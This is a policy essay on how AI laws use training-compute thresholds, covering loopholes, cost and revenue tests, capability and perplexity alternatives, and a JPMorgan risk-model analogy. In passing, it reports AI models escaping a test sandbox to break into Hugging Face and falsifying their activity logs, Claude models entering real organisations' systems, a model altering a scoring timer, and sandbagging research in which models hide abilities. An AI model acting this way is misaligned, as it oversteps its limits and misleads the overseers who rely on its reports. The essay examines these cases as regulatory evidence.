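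The EU counts the compute used to generate private training data, but this adds little when one company copies from another. The largest campaign Anthropic has alleged involved 151 million exchanges. If each answer had 1,000 tokens and Claude were the size of the model in the example, generating those answers would have taken about 1.2 × 10²³ operations, roughly 1 percent of the EU's threshold. The copier would probably not know the true figure, because it would not know how large Claude is.

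A developer could also train a teacher model above the compute threshold, keep it private and sell only a smaller model distilled from it. Pistillo and Villalobos call this an "incognito" model. California's definition of a frontier developer depends on training a model, so the teacher would count there even if it were never sold. California also requires large developers to send it summaries of the risks from using their models internally. The EU's duties generally begin when a developer places a model on the market. The EU guidelines extend this to internal processes essential for providing a product to others, but whether producing training data is such a process would have to be assessed case by case.

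Expansion means adding new, untrained parameters to a trained model and continuing the training. The larger model learns faster than one trained from scratch, and in published experiments this saved 20 to 76 percent of the compute. Expansion creates two gaps in a compute limit. The original training and the expansion might each stay below the limit even though their sum exceeds it. Or the sum might stay below the limit while the model becomes as capable as one trained from scratch with compute above the limit.

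Current law has mostly closed the first loophole. The EU's guidelines count the compute behind any existing parameters that a developer builds into a new model, and California counts "other material modifications". No law has closed the second loophole. Pistillo and Villalobos would halve the thresholds for expanded models, or cut them to a fifth if regulators want to allow for the largest savings. But the experiments they cite used models such as BERT-Base and GPT-2 Medium, which are more than a thousand times smaller than the model in the example. Regulators would need evidence from much larger models to choose a figure with confidence.

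### Computing at the time of use

Developers can also improve a model's performance by increasing inference compute, the compute it uses to answer each question. For instance, they can let it reason for longer or produce many answers and choose the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. For mathematics and coding, they estimate that 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

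One proposal would convert extra inference compute into the training compute that would have produced the same performance. Under this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations but normally run with a thousand times the usual inference compute would count as a 10²⁶-operation model. None of the current thresholds works this way. The EU counts inference used to produce training data, but not inference used to answer customers.

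One difficulty is that customers decide how much inference to buy, often after the model has been released. The same model could be below the line for a customer who wants quick answers and above it for one who lets it work overnight, so a developer would not know its legal position when training began. The California Department of Technology, which must recommend updates to the state's definitions every year, has to try to let developers find out as early as possible whether the law covers them. It must also favour simple definitions that outsiders can check. A conversion rate that differs between coding and ordinary conversation would be neither simple nor easy to check.

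Pistillo and Villalobos also point out that models that rely on heavy inference are expensive to run for many users, which may discourage developers from using heavy inference to stay below a threshold. The expense is less of a deterrent to a developer with only a few important uses in mind. Someone who needs a single answer to a dangerous question could spend far more on it than a company could spend on each of a million daily customers.

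### Building on another company's model

Cumulative counting is simple if one company does all the training, but many companies fine-tune models that others have made. Suppose company A trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and company B fine-tunes it with 10²². Under California law, the result is a frontier model because the total includes the original run. It is less clear whether B becomes a frontier developer, with the duties that follow.

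California defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the definition of such a model. On one reading, B is not covered because it used only 10²² operations itself. On the other, B is covered because the definition counts the computing power used in the original run, so anyone who trains the model further meets the threshold. New York's text has the same wording.

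Davis Wright Tremaine concludes in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies which only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. Fine-tuning goes further than these activities, and Cooley advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

The narrower reading fits the words better, because the definition refers to compute that "the person has used". It also avoids the absurd result that a small firm spending a few thousand dollars on fine-tuning has to file the same reports as the company that built the model. But it leaves a gap when companies train a model separately. If company A trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and company B independently adds 3 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, but neither company has used 10²⁶. Under California's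 law, the result would be a frontier model, but neither company would be a frontier developer. New York's regulator has broad power to make rules and might be able to settle the question there, but California's law gives its agencies no similar power.

The EU treats later training differently depending on who does it. Training by the original developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model. Another company generally takes on a developer's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, which would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations for the model in the example. If the company doesn't know the original total and can't estimate it, the limit for a model above the systemic-risk line is a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that modified the example model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore take on the duties only if it didn't know the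 original total and couldn't estimate it.

The Commission admits that few modifications now meet its one-third threshold. It chose a relative limit because adding a fixed amount of data takes more compute on a larger model, so a limit set at a fixed number of operations would treat the same change differently depending on the model's size. The threshold is more than twice the 15 percent that Pistillo and Villalobos propose, but theirs determines whether fine-tuning counts at all, while the Commission's determines who is responsible for the modified model.

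Decentralized training makes responsibility even harder to assign. Developers usually train a large model on chips in one place, but several organisations can share the work over the internet by training copies of the model on their own chips and periodically combining the results. Total compute remains well defined, because 6PD doesn't depend on where the chips are. The hardware formula is harder to apply, because someone has to collect the chip type, running time and utilization from every participant.

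If 50 organisations contribute 4 × 10²⁴ operations each, the model's total is 2 × 10²⁶, but no participant has used more than 4 percent of California's threshold. The law would apply to the project's organiser only if directing other people's machines counts as using their computing power. The EU's approach works better here because it defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. One organisation can therefore be responsible even if others supplied the chips.

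### Limits on cost and revenue

Some bills have added a dollar amount to the compute threshold. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* records that, under SB 1047, a model's training also had to cost more than $100 million. For a fine-tuned version of such a model, the cost had to exceed $10 million. The first version of New York's bill combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of $100 million. Because a model had to meet both tests, adding a cost test could only reduce the number of models covered.

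A cost test is attractive because it spares developers with little money. But as computing gets cheaper, a university may one day be able to afford 10²⁶ operations, and the test could then exempt its model even though the lower cost would not make the model any safer.

Whether a model meets a cost test depends on the price of computing. A chip with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, running at 40 percent utilization, performs 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations in an hour, so 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the training run costs $139 million and exceeds the $100 million threshold, but at $1 it costs only $69 million. The cost reaches the threshold at $1.44 per chip-hour. Falling computing prices would therefore have made these cost tests looser over time.

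SB 1047 priced training compute at the average market price of cloud computing at the start of training, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". This was sensible in one respect, because a company that owns its chips might otherwise have reported only electricity and wear, while a competitor renting the same chips reported the full rent. But cloud providers charge different prices for immediate use and for long contracts, so the average depends on which prices it includes. Without distorting any market, a developer could defend an average of $1.30 an hour or one of $1.60, which for a run of exactly 10²⁶ operations give costs of $90 million and $111 million.

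This would have mattered for many of the first models to cross the compute threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos, using figures from the research group Epoch AI, estimate that a run of 10²⁶ operations costs around $100 million. A model just above the compute threshold would therefore also have been close to the cost threshold, where a small difference in the assumed price decides whether the model meets the cost test.

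The current state laws instead use revenue, to decide which frontier developers have additional duties. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. In California and New York, every frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, but only large ones must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send the state summaries of their risk assessments. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the figure in SB 53 was originally $100 million and was raised, along with several other changes, to meet objections to the bill.

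Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, not the danger of its models. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train a model far above 10²⁶ and escape the heavier duties until its sales grew. The test is based on revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that passed $500 million in sales in March 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028.

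Revenue is harder to adjust than an estimate of utilization, since companies already report it to tax authorities and often to auditors, but it still depends on accounting choices. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a model through a cloud company, which keeps $150 million. The developer might record revenue of $600 million or $450 million, depending on which company counts as the seller, and only the first figure is above the threshold. Dividing the business between subsidiaries would not bring the developer below the threshold, because the law combines the revenues of all affiliates. The laws on compute have no equally clear rule for combining the computing operations that separate companies contribute to one model.

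## Whether training compute still tracks risk

An accurate count of training compute helps a regulator only if models trained with more compute are generally more dangerous. President Biden's executive order set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, and EU negotiators agreed on 10²⁵ that December. Both thresholds were based on experience with models that learned mostly by predicting text. Developers have since changed how they train models, so a model's total training compute is now a weaker predictor of what it can do.

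### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler made a detailed case for these thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (May 2024). Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and therefore potentially more dangerous. A developer can estimate the total before training starts, and outsiders can check it against records of chips and cloud use. Large runs are also expensive, so developers above a high threshold can usually afford to comply.

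Heim and Koessler propose using training compute as a first filter. They don't think it measures risk well enough to determine what safeguards a model needs. Crossing the compute threshold should lead to notification and closer examination, and the examination should determine what else the developer has to do.

They also consider compute hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it normally gets a weaker model. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, cutting a run from 10²⁷ operations to 10²⁶ would raise a model's prediction error by about 41 percent, a lot to give up to avoid some reports. Cutting a run from 1.1 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁶ would raise it by only 1.4 percent, less than the 2 percent they treat as the smallest meaningful difference. The argument therefore works only for models far above the threshold.

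### Objections from Hooker and Epoch AI

Sara Hooker published the best-known criticism two months later, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. No model in public use had yet crossed the executive order's threshold, so lawmakers were guessing what would happen when one did.

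One of her examples is Falcon 180B, a model from September 2023 with 180 billion parameters. Llama 3 8B, which came out seven months later with 8 billion, easily outperformed it. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in size, because Meta trained Llama on far more text. By the 6PD formula, training took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations for Falcon and about 7 × 10²³ for Llama, or about a fifth as many.

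Researchers at Epoch AI had estimated how fast such savings accumulate. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, from March 2024, Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues compared more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. To keep catching models of the same ability, a threshold L₀ would have to fall after t months to

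L₀ × 2^(−t/8).

At this rate, by December 2026, 38 months after the executive order set its threshold, a developer could match an October 2023 model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using about 3.7 × 10²⁴. The slow end of the range gives 1.5 × 10²⁵ and the fast end 5 × 10²³. These estimates extend an old trend beyond its data, and the trend concerns how well models predict text, which isn't the same as how much harm they could do. But even the slow estimate implies that the threshold has become almost seven times looser without any change in the law.

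In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, published in September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less total compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was more capable and came out about six months later. Developers had found that reinforcement learning improved a model more per dollar than additional pretraining did, but they hadn't yet had time to scale it up to the size of pretraining. Epoch expected total training compute to rise again once they had. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, and none of the laws counts that.

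Supporters and critics of compute thresholds agree that training compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they disagree about which mistakes matter. If a threshold flags a harmless model, a later evaluation can clear it. A dangerous model below the threshold may never be evaluated, although the EU can still designate it as posing systemic risk. The case for using compute as a first filter therefore depends on dangerous models rarely falling below the threshold, and the evidence that this is rare has weakened since 2024.

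### Forecasts of how many models will cross each line

A fixed compute threshold also covers more models as computing gets cheaper. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (April 2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning projected the total compute available for training and how developers would divide it among models of different sizes. They expect, with 90 percent confidence, 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028. They also expect each year to add more new models than the year before.

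Another option is a threshold that moves with the largest training run so far and covers every model within a factor of ten of it. The median forecast for this threshold was 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028. A regulator with a small staff could examine that many closely, but probably not the dozens a year that a fixed threshold would eventually cover.

By 2028, many models above the fixed compute thresholds will be well behind the leading models. Whether that makes them harmless is disputed. A model that could help somebody make a weapon in 2026 can still do so in 2028, even if newer models are much better. But a regulator worried about new and unfamiliar abilities will care mostly about the leading models. The forecast also depends on developers continuing to put their growing supply of compute into larger runs. Late in 2026, a leading company disclosed that many of its runs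 had been smaller than outsiders thought.

### Claude models below the line

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including models that had "pushed the frontier of capabilities". *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026), an article in Taiwan's *Liberty Times* (自由時報), reports that he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the figure included reinforcement learning and other training after the original run.

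If this is right, some of the most capable models in the world were not frontier models under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if any of its models had crossed the compute threshold, but for the models below it, Anthropic would not have to publish the reports the law requires for each new frontier model. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, so the statement doesn't show that any Claude model was below that one.

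McCandlish gave no total for any single model and did not say what he had counted. The second omission matters because a total can be much lower if it leaves out the compute used for synthetic data or a teacher model.

Outsiders can't fill the gap. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to backslashN's post, had earlier estimated that one recent generation of Claude Opus models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the original run alone. He now thinks several of them were below 10²⁶. He notes that "most" still allows for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. These are guesses, but the size of his revision shows how little an informed outsider can tell about a training run. Heim and Koessler counted outside verification among the strengths of compute, but it would require company records that the public doesn't have.

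The disclosure looks much more like drift than manipulation. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs around $100 million, so a method that halves the compute saves around $50 million or produces a better model for the same money. Any developer would want that even without the law. Staying under California's threshold brings little legal benefit by comparison, because a developer that crosses it mainly takes on duties to report and publish.

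The man who deposited $9,900 stayed just under the reporting threshold, and a developer avoiding a compute threshold would also have a reason to stop just short of it. A cluster of models at 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore look suspicious, while totals scattered between 2 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ would not. backslashN quotes Anthropic as saying that in many cases its models used "considerably less" than 10²⁶. This suggests that the totals are scattered rather than clustered, but only figures for each model could confirm it.

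The law's coverage doesn't depend on why a developer stays below the compute threshold, and drift below it makes later evasion easier. Heim and Koessler's argument that compute is hard to game assumes that a developer gives up capability by staying below the threshold. A company that can already build leading models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations gives up much less.

Compute may still be a reasonable way to rank one company's models at a given time. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's most capable models were also its largest. Mythos was the model that the company withheld from the public in April because of its hacking ability. But a compute threshold written into a statute applies to models from different years, and compute is a much worse way to compare those.

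### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, the models got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI itself made its role public. California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

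That phrase could refer to the models' training compute or to the harm they did. The office later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which doesn't settle the matter.

State documents suggest that the harm threshold is the most likely answer. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for the same hearing, says developers must report incidents that result in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. No one has reported any of these at Hugging Face, so by the paper's description no report would be required, however much compute the models had used.

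The compute threshold is harder to rule out as an additional reason, because the paper doesn't give the models' total training compute. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident. The remark makes at least as much sense if she meant compute, since a company reaches an incident threshold only when something goes wrong. Either way, she was describing the situation in 2025, so her remark doesn't cover the models that OpenAI tested in 2026.

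The models' unreleased status can't be the whole explanation. According to the Assembly's paper, the public could already use one of the two. SB 53 also covers the risks of internal use and requires developers to summarise those risks for the state, as Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* explains.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* points to another condition, an exclusion for safety evaluations. The exclusion applies to only one of the four kinds of critical safety incident in the statute, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The other three kinds require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exclusion covers only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI had designed its test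 to measure hacking, not deception.

In late August, more than two weeks after Snow testified, the research organisation METR reported that the models had falsified parts of their own activity logs. That could amount to deceiving the developer. Whether it also showed a materially increased risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgement, and Mission Local's account doesn't mention Cal OES reconsidering the question after METR's report. The harm threshold explains why the break-in itself didn't have to be reported, but it may not exempt everything else the models did.

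Lowering the compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations, with the same definition of an incident, would have led to the same result. A threshold in deaths and dollars of damage is harder to distort than a proxy, because a developer can't easily change the number without changing the harm. But it gives no warning, since the state learns about a dangerous model only after deaths, injuries or enormous losses.

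*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to apply earlier, while frontier models are being trained and evaluated. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. This requirement depends on what a model does rather than on how much damage follows. But it would still cover only frontier models, so the compute threshold would determine which models developers have to monitor.

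OpenAI's amendment could exclude some important cases. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 of its own test logs and found three in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations, according to testimony in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). If those models were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, the amendment would not have covered them. Under the present law, the incidents would not have been reportable even if they had caused an injury.

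Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local that the earlier bill would have covered the OpenAI incident. SB 1047 had the same 10²⁶ compute threshold, plus a cost test, so any difference would have come from its other provisions. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom criticised SB 1047 for applying only to the largest and most expensive models, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security". A year later he signed SB 53, which kept the compute threshold.

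### California's review of its definition

The legislature knew that the threshold might become outdated. In one of the law's findings, it accepted that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that this may require further legislation (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

An earlier draft of the bill would have let the state respond faster by allowing the Attorney General to adjust the definition by regulation. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments removed that power and excluded all foundation models below the compute threshold. The Department of Technology can now only recommend a new definition, and the legislature has to pass it. The department's first annual recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, four weeks after McCandlish's statement.

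A separate review began in September, when Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Its preamble cites AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat security measures. The resulting recommendations, which the state published on 18 November, call for mandatory standards, independent testing during training and before release, wider incident reporting, and power to limit AI systems that design their own successors. They would also let the state order an emergency shutdown, which LAist's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) calls a kill switch.

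The summary of proposals in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) offers no replacement for the 10²⁶ threshold, but it does propose that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". Taken literally, this would apply the basic duties regardless of compute, even to a two-person start-up. In practice, the state would probably need a way to exempt small or harmless projects, and would then have to choose a proxy for risk again.

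*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one of the main decisions in putting SB 53 into practice. It also treats the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. If so, a threshold that misses capable models leaves those models uncovered and gives the state less information for setting the next threshold.

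### The dispute over a federal line at 10²⁵

According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, and American bills often set a high training-compute threshold. In late 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal safety legislation, citing dangers that included biological attacks and loss of human control. The proposal would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which is the EU's threshold and a tenth of California's.

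David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objected on 30 November to a proposed threshold of 10²⁵ operations. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said that leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, so the threshold would be about 100 times too low to single them out. It would also cover smaller companies and independent developers. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so a large laboratory can absorb it more easily than a small competitor. By this argument, Anthropic, as a large laboratory, would gain from the rules it supports.

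McCandlish's statement, made four days later, weakens the first part of the objection. If some leading models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, they were under ten times the proposed limit, rather than 100 times, and a federal limit at California's level would not have covered them. The statement also helps Anthropic's side of the argument, and nobody outside the company can check it, which is another reason to want totals for each model.

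The objection about cost is stronger, though it depends on who counts as the developer. At $2 per chip-hour, as in the earlier example, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. Hobbyists can't pay that, but a company that can may still have few lawyers. Independent developers who fine-tune published models could come under the law after spending much less, unless Congress adopts something like the EU's one-third rule for modified models.

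In Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2028, lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ only about doubles the number of models covered. Developers who sell in the EU already have to notify the European Commission at the lower figure, so their extra work would depend mainly on how far the American duties differed from the EU's.

A lower number would not stay right for long, however. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, it falls tenfold in

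8 × log₂(10) ≈ 27 months.

Lowering the threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would therefore offset a little over two years of better algorithms. Across Epoch AI's range for the rate of improvement, the offset could be from 17 months to almost four years. Congress would then have to lower the threshold again, bringing in smaller developers each time, or accept that the law covered less than intended.

### Testing capabilities instead

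A regulator could test what models can do and ignore how much compute their training used. This would cover an efficient model that falls below a compute threshold and exempt a large model with weak capabilities. But nobody can test a model before it is trained, so a developer wouldn't know in advance whether the law would apply. Someone also has to decide which models to test, and Heim and Koessler propose using compute to do that.

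Capability tests are also easier to game than a compute total. In *AI Sandbagging* (June 2024), Teun van der Weij and colleagues got leading models to do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while keeping their scores on harmless ones. They also trained models to hide a particular ability from anyone without a password. This resembles a defeat device in a car but is harder to police, because a car's emissions can be measured on the road, whereas a tester may never discover an ability that a model doesn't display. Developers can also get a low score without deception, by not trying hard to bring out the model's best performance.

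Pretraining loss is a cheaper measure of capability. It records how badly a model predicts text after the original run. If the model gives the correct next tokens probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its loss is

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n,

and its perplexity is e raised to that number. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Lower is better. Unlike compute, loss improves when algorithms do, so it would register the progress that McCandlish described.

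In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures and proposed that developers agree on limits based partly on them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool, but one of the three drawbacks he sees in using it as a limit is that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A developer could leave the loss unchanged and still make the finished model much more capable.

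*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who wasn't sure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it much better than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for so much of the recent acceleration. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover would support a limit on perplexity, though they prefer other measures. They consider perplexity gameable, and point out that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, so its perplexity would make it look weaker than it was.

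Comparing loss between companies' models is difficult even when everyone is honest. If one company's tokenizer divides the same text into more tokens, each token is easier to predict on average, so a model of the same quality will have a lower loss per token. The companies would have to agree on which text to use and what unit to count it in.

### Rules for companies and lines that move

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (June 2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating companies instead of models. The law would apply to developers that spend more than a set amount on AI research and development, and would cover everything they do, including work on models they never release. It wouldn't matter whether a particular Claude model had used 9 × 10²⁵ operations or 1.1 × 10²⁶. This would also address Sacks's objection, because small developers would be exempt.

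The result of a spending test would depend on accounting. A company that sells both cloud services and AI has some freedom to decide which engineers and chips count as AI research, and several firms can share a project so that none of them spends enough to qualify. The test also fails in the case raised in SB 53's finding, in which a small company builds a dangerous model cheaply. Efficient algorithms make that case more likely, so spending, like compute, becomes a less reliable proxy for risk over time, though probably more slowly, since a company's total spending covers many models and experiments.

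The simplest change to the present laws is to let the threshold move. Hooker recommended thresholds that adjust over time, and Kumar and Manning's version, set at a tenth of the largest run so far, would keep the number of covered models steady. But it makes each developer's legal obligations depend on other developers' training runs. If the largest run is 10²⁷ operations, the threshold is 10²⁶. If a company then reports a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold rises to 5 × 10²⁶, and a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations is no longer covered, although nothing about it has changed. The threshold rises in the same way if the company has overestimated its total, so a regulator would have to check that figure with particular care.

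The threshold would also move in the wrong direction for one of the law's purposes. It has to rise as developers build bigger data centres if it is to track the largest projects, but it has to fall as algorithms improve if it is to keep covering models with a given dangerous ability. If Sacks is right that the largest models use about 10²⁷ operations, a threshold at a tenth of that would have excluded most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier.

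## Limits measured by the party they bind

Anthropic's statement about its Claude models is hard to check because Anthropic both trained the models and produced the totals. Under every compute threshold in force, the developer estimates its own training compute and reports the result to the regulator.

This makes a reading easy to move. Eisenberg had to buy large amounts of MNGO to raise its price, but a company that runs its own instrument can move the reading by changing the method. It mainly risks a penalty if somebody finds out, and if the new method is defensible, there may be no penalty.

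The company can report a figure that is too low without falsifying anything. Suppose it has five honest ways to estimate a quantity, each right on average but with a standard deviation of 20 percent. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the lowest of the five estimates will be about 23 percent too low on average. With only two methods, the lower estimate will be about 11 percent too low on average. A company that always reports its lowest estimate could defend every figure it publishes. The European Commission's 30 percent margin gives a developer near the threshold some freedom to do this.

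The party being measured can also be an AI model. In 2025, METR reported that a model had altered the timer used to score the speed of its code.

### JPMorgan's new risk model

The best-documented case comes from JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank. Its Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. The office's London traders also held a portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. In 2012 this portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion. The bank published its own review in January 2013, and in March the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a fuller account, *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*. The press had nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale.

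One of the office's main limits used value at risk (VaR), an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. JPMorgan's version looked one day ahead at a confidence level of 95 percent, which means that

P(one-day loss > VaR) = 0.05.

If VaR is $95 million, the bank should lose more than $95 million on about one trading day in 20. VaR does not measure how much more.

The office's VaR limit was $95 million, and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. In mid-January 2012 the derivatives pushed both readings over their limits, and the bank's reading stayed over for four days. Jamie Dimon, the chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. On 27 January the office's VaR was $132 million. On 30 January the office switched to a new model, and its VaR was $66 million. The traders still held the risk, and the new model alone had moved the reading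 from 39 percent above the office's limit to about 31 percent below it.

The office now had room to take more risk, and its traders did so. The net face value of the portfolio grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion at the end of March. Demos, a think tank that campaigns for stricter bank regulation, argues that the traders increased their bet in the hope of recovering their losses.

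On 10 April the office first reported a loss of $6 million for the day, then revised it to $400 million 90 minutes later. The revised loss was six times the new model's VaR in late January and three times the old model's. The comparison is rough because the portfolio had grown since then, but it suggests that the old model did not reliably measure the danger either. VaR usually assumes that a bank can exit its positions at close to current prices. By April this portfolio was too large to sell without moving the market, much as a large deposit of a thinly traded coin would be.

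In April, JPMorgan told investors that the office's average VaR for the first quarter was $67 million. In May, it withdrew the new model and restated the average as $129 million. The Congressional Research Service's *JP Morgan Trading Losses* notes concerns that the bank's change in reporting may not have disclosed the risks adequately. Four months after withdrawing the model, the bank revised it again, which lowered its overall VaR by 20 percent, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*. Investors had little way to tell whether this revision was a real improvement.

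### Error and intent

Both inquiries found that the new model was badly made. Its designer had never built a VaR model, and employees copied data into it by hand. The bank's internal reviewers found that it ran on spreadsheets and was "error prone", according to CFO, a magazine for finance executives.

The bank's review describes one mistake in a spreadsheet, which divided each change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates instead of their average. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet gave 10/210, or 4.8 percent, instead of 10/105, or 9.5 percent. The sum is twice the average, so the mistake halved every change it affected and made the market look half as volatile. The reviewers couldn't say how much this had lowered VaR, because they didn't know whether the mistake affected every instrument in the portfolio.

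GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan* reports that the bank's review blamed a series of operational errors in the model for masking the losses. Senate investigators also found evidence that employees had deliberately tried to lower the measured risk by changing the models instead of reducing the positions. Emails showed that people in the office expected the new model to end the breach and wanted it approved quickly. Demos adds that banks should normally run a new model beside the old one for several months, which JPMorgan did not do.

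The two accounts are compatible. The spreadsheet mistake was probably an accident, but the rush to approve a model that would end a breach was deliberate. The bank's review accepts that its model reviewers were under pressure to finish, which may have made them more willing to overlook flaws. If the mistake had doubled VaR, traders already over their limit would have had good reason to look for it. Because it halved the changes and so lowered VaR, it went uncorrected for more than three months. Neither inquiry had to prove a plan to deceive in order to show that the office's wish for a lower number affected which errors were corrected.

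The bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, could have intervened. It received reports showing that the bank had broken its risk limits hundreds of times, but its officials told the Senate they had focused on parts of the bank they thought riskier. Mother Jones' *I Can’t Keep This Going* (2013) reports that Senator Carl Levin asked one official whether the new risk measurements should have been a red flag, and the official said yes.

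Keeping the old model might not have prevented the loss, because a second measure of risk is useful only if someone has to act on it. Another limit restricted how much the portfolio could lose from a small, fixed rise in the cost of insuring against default. The traders were 100 percent over it in January and more than 1,000 percent over by mid-April, and the bank let them continue. JPMorgan Chase (2012) conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* that its scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio.

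The traders' valuations also raised a question of intent. According to Mother Jones, the Senate report found that managers had pressed traders to understate losses by some $660 million over several months by changing how they calculated them. US prosecutors charged two former employees over the valuations in 2013 but dropped the charges in 2017. No criminal court decided who had meant to mislead whom, despite the emails, recorded calls and 300-page Senate report.

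### What outsiders can check about training compute

A developer's compute total depends on choices like those JPMorgan made, but outsiders could check parts of it against records that other people keep or that are hard to invent afterwards.

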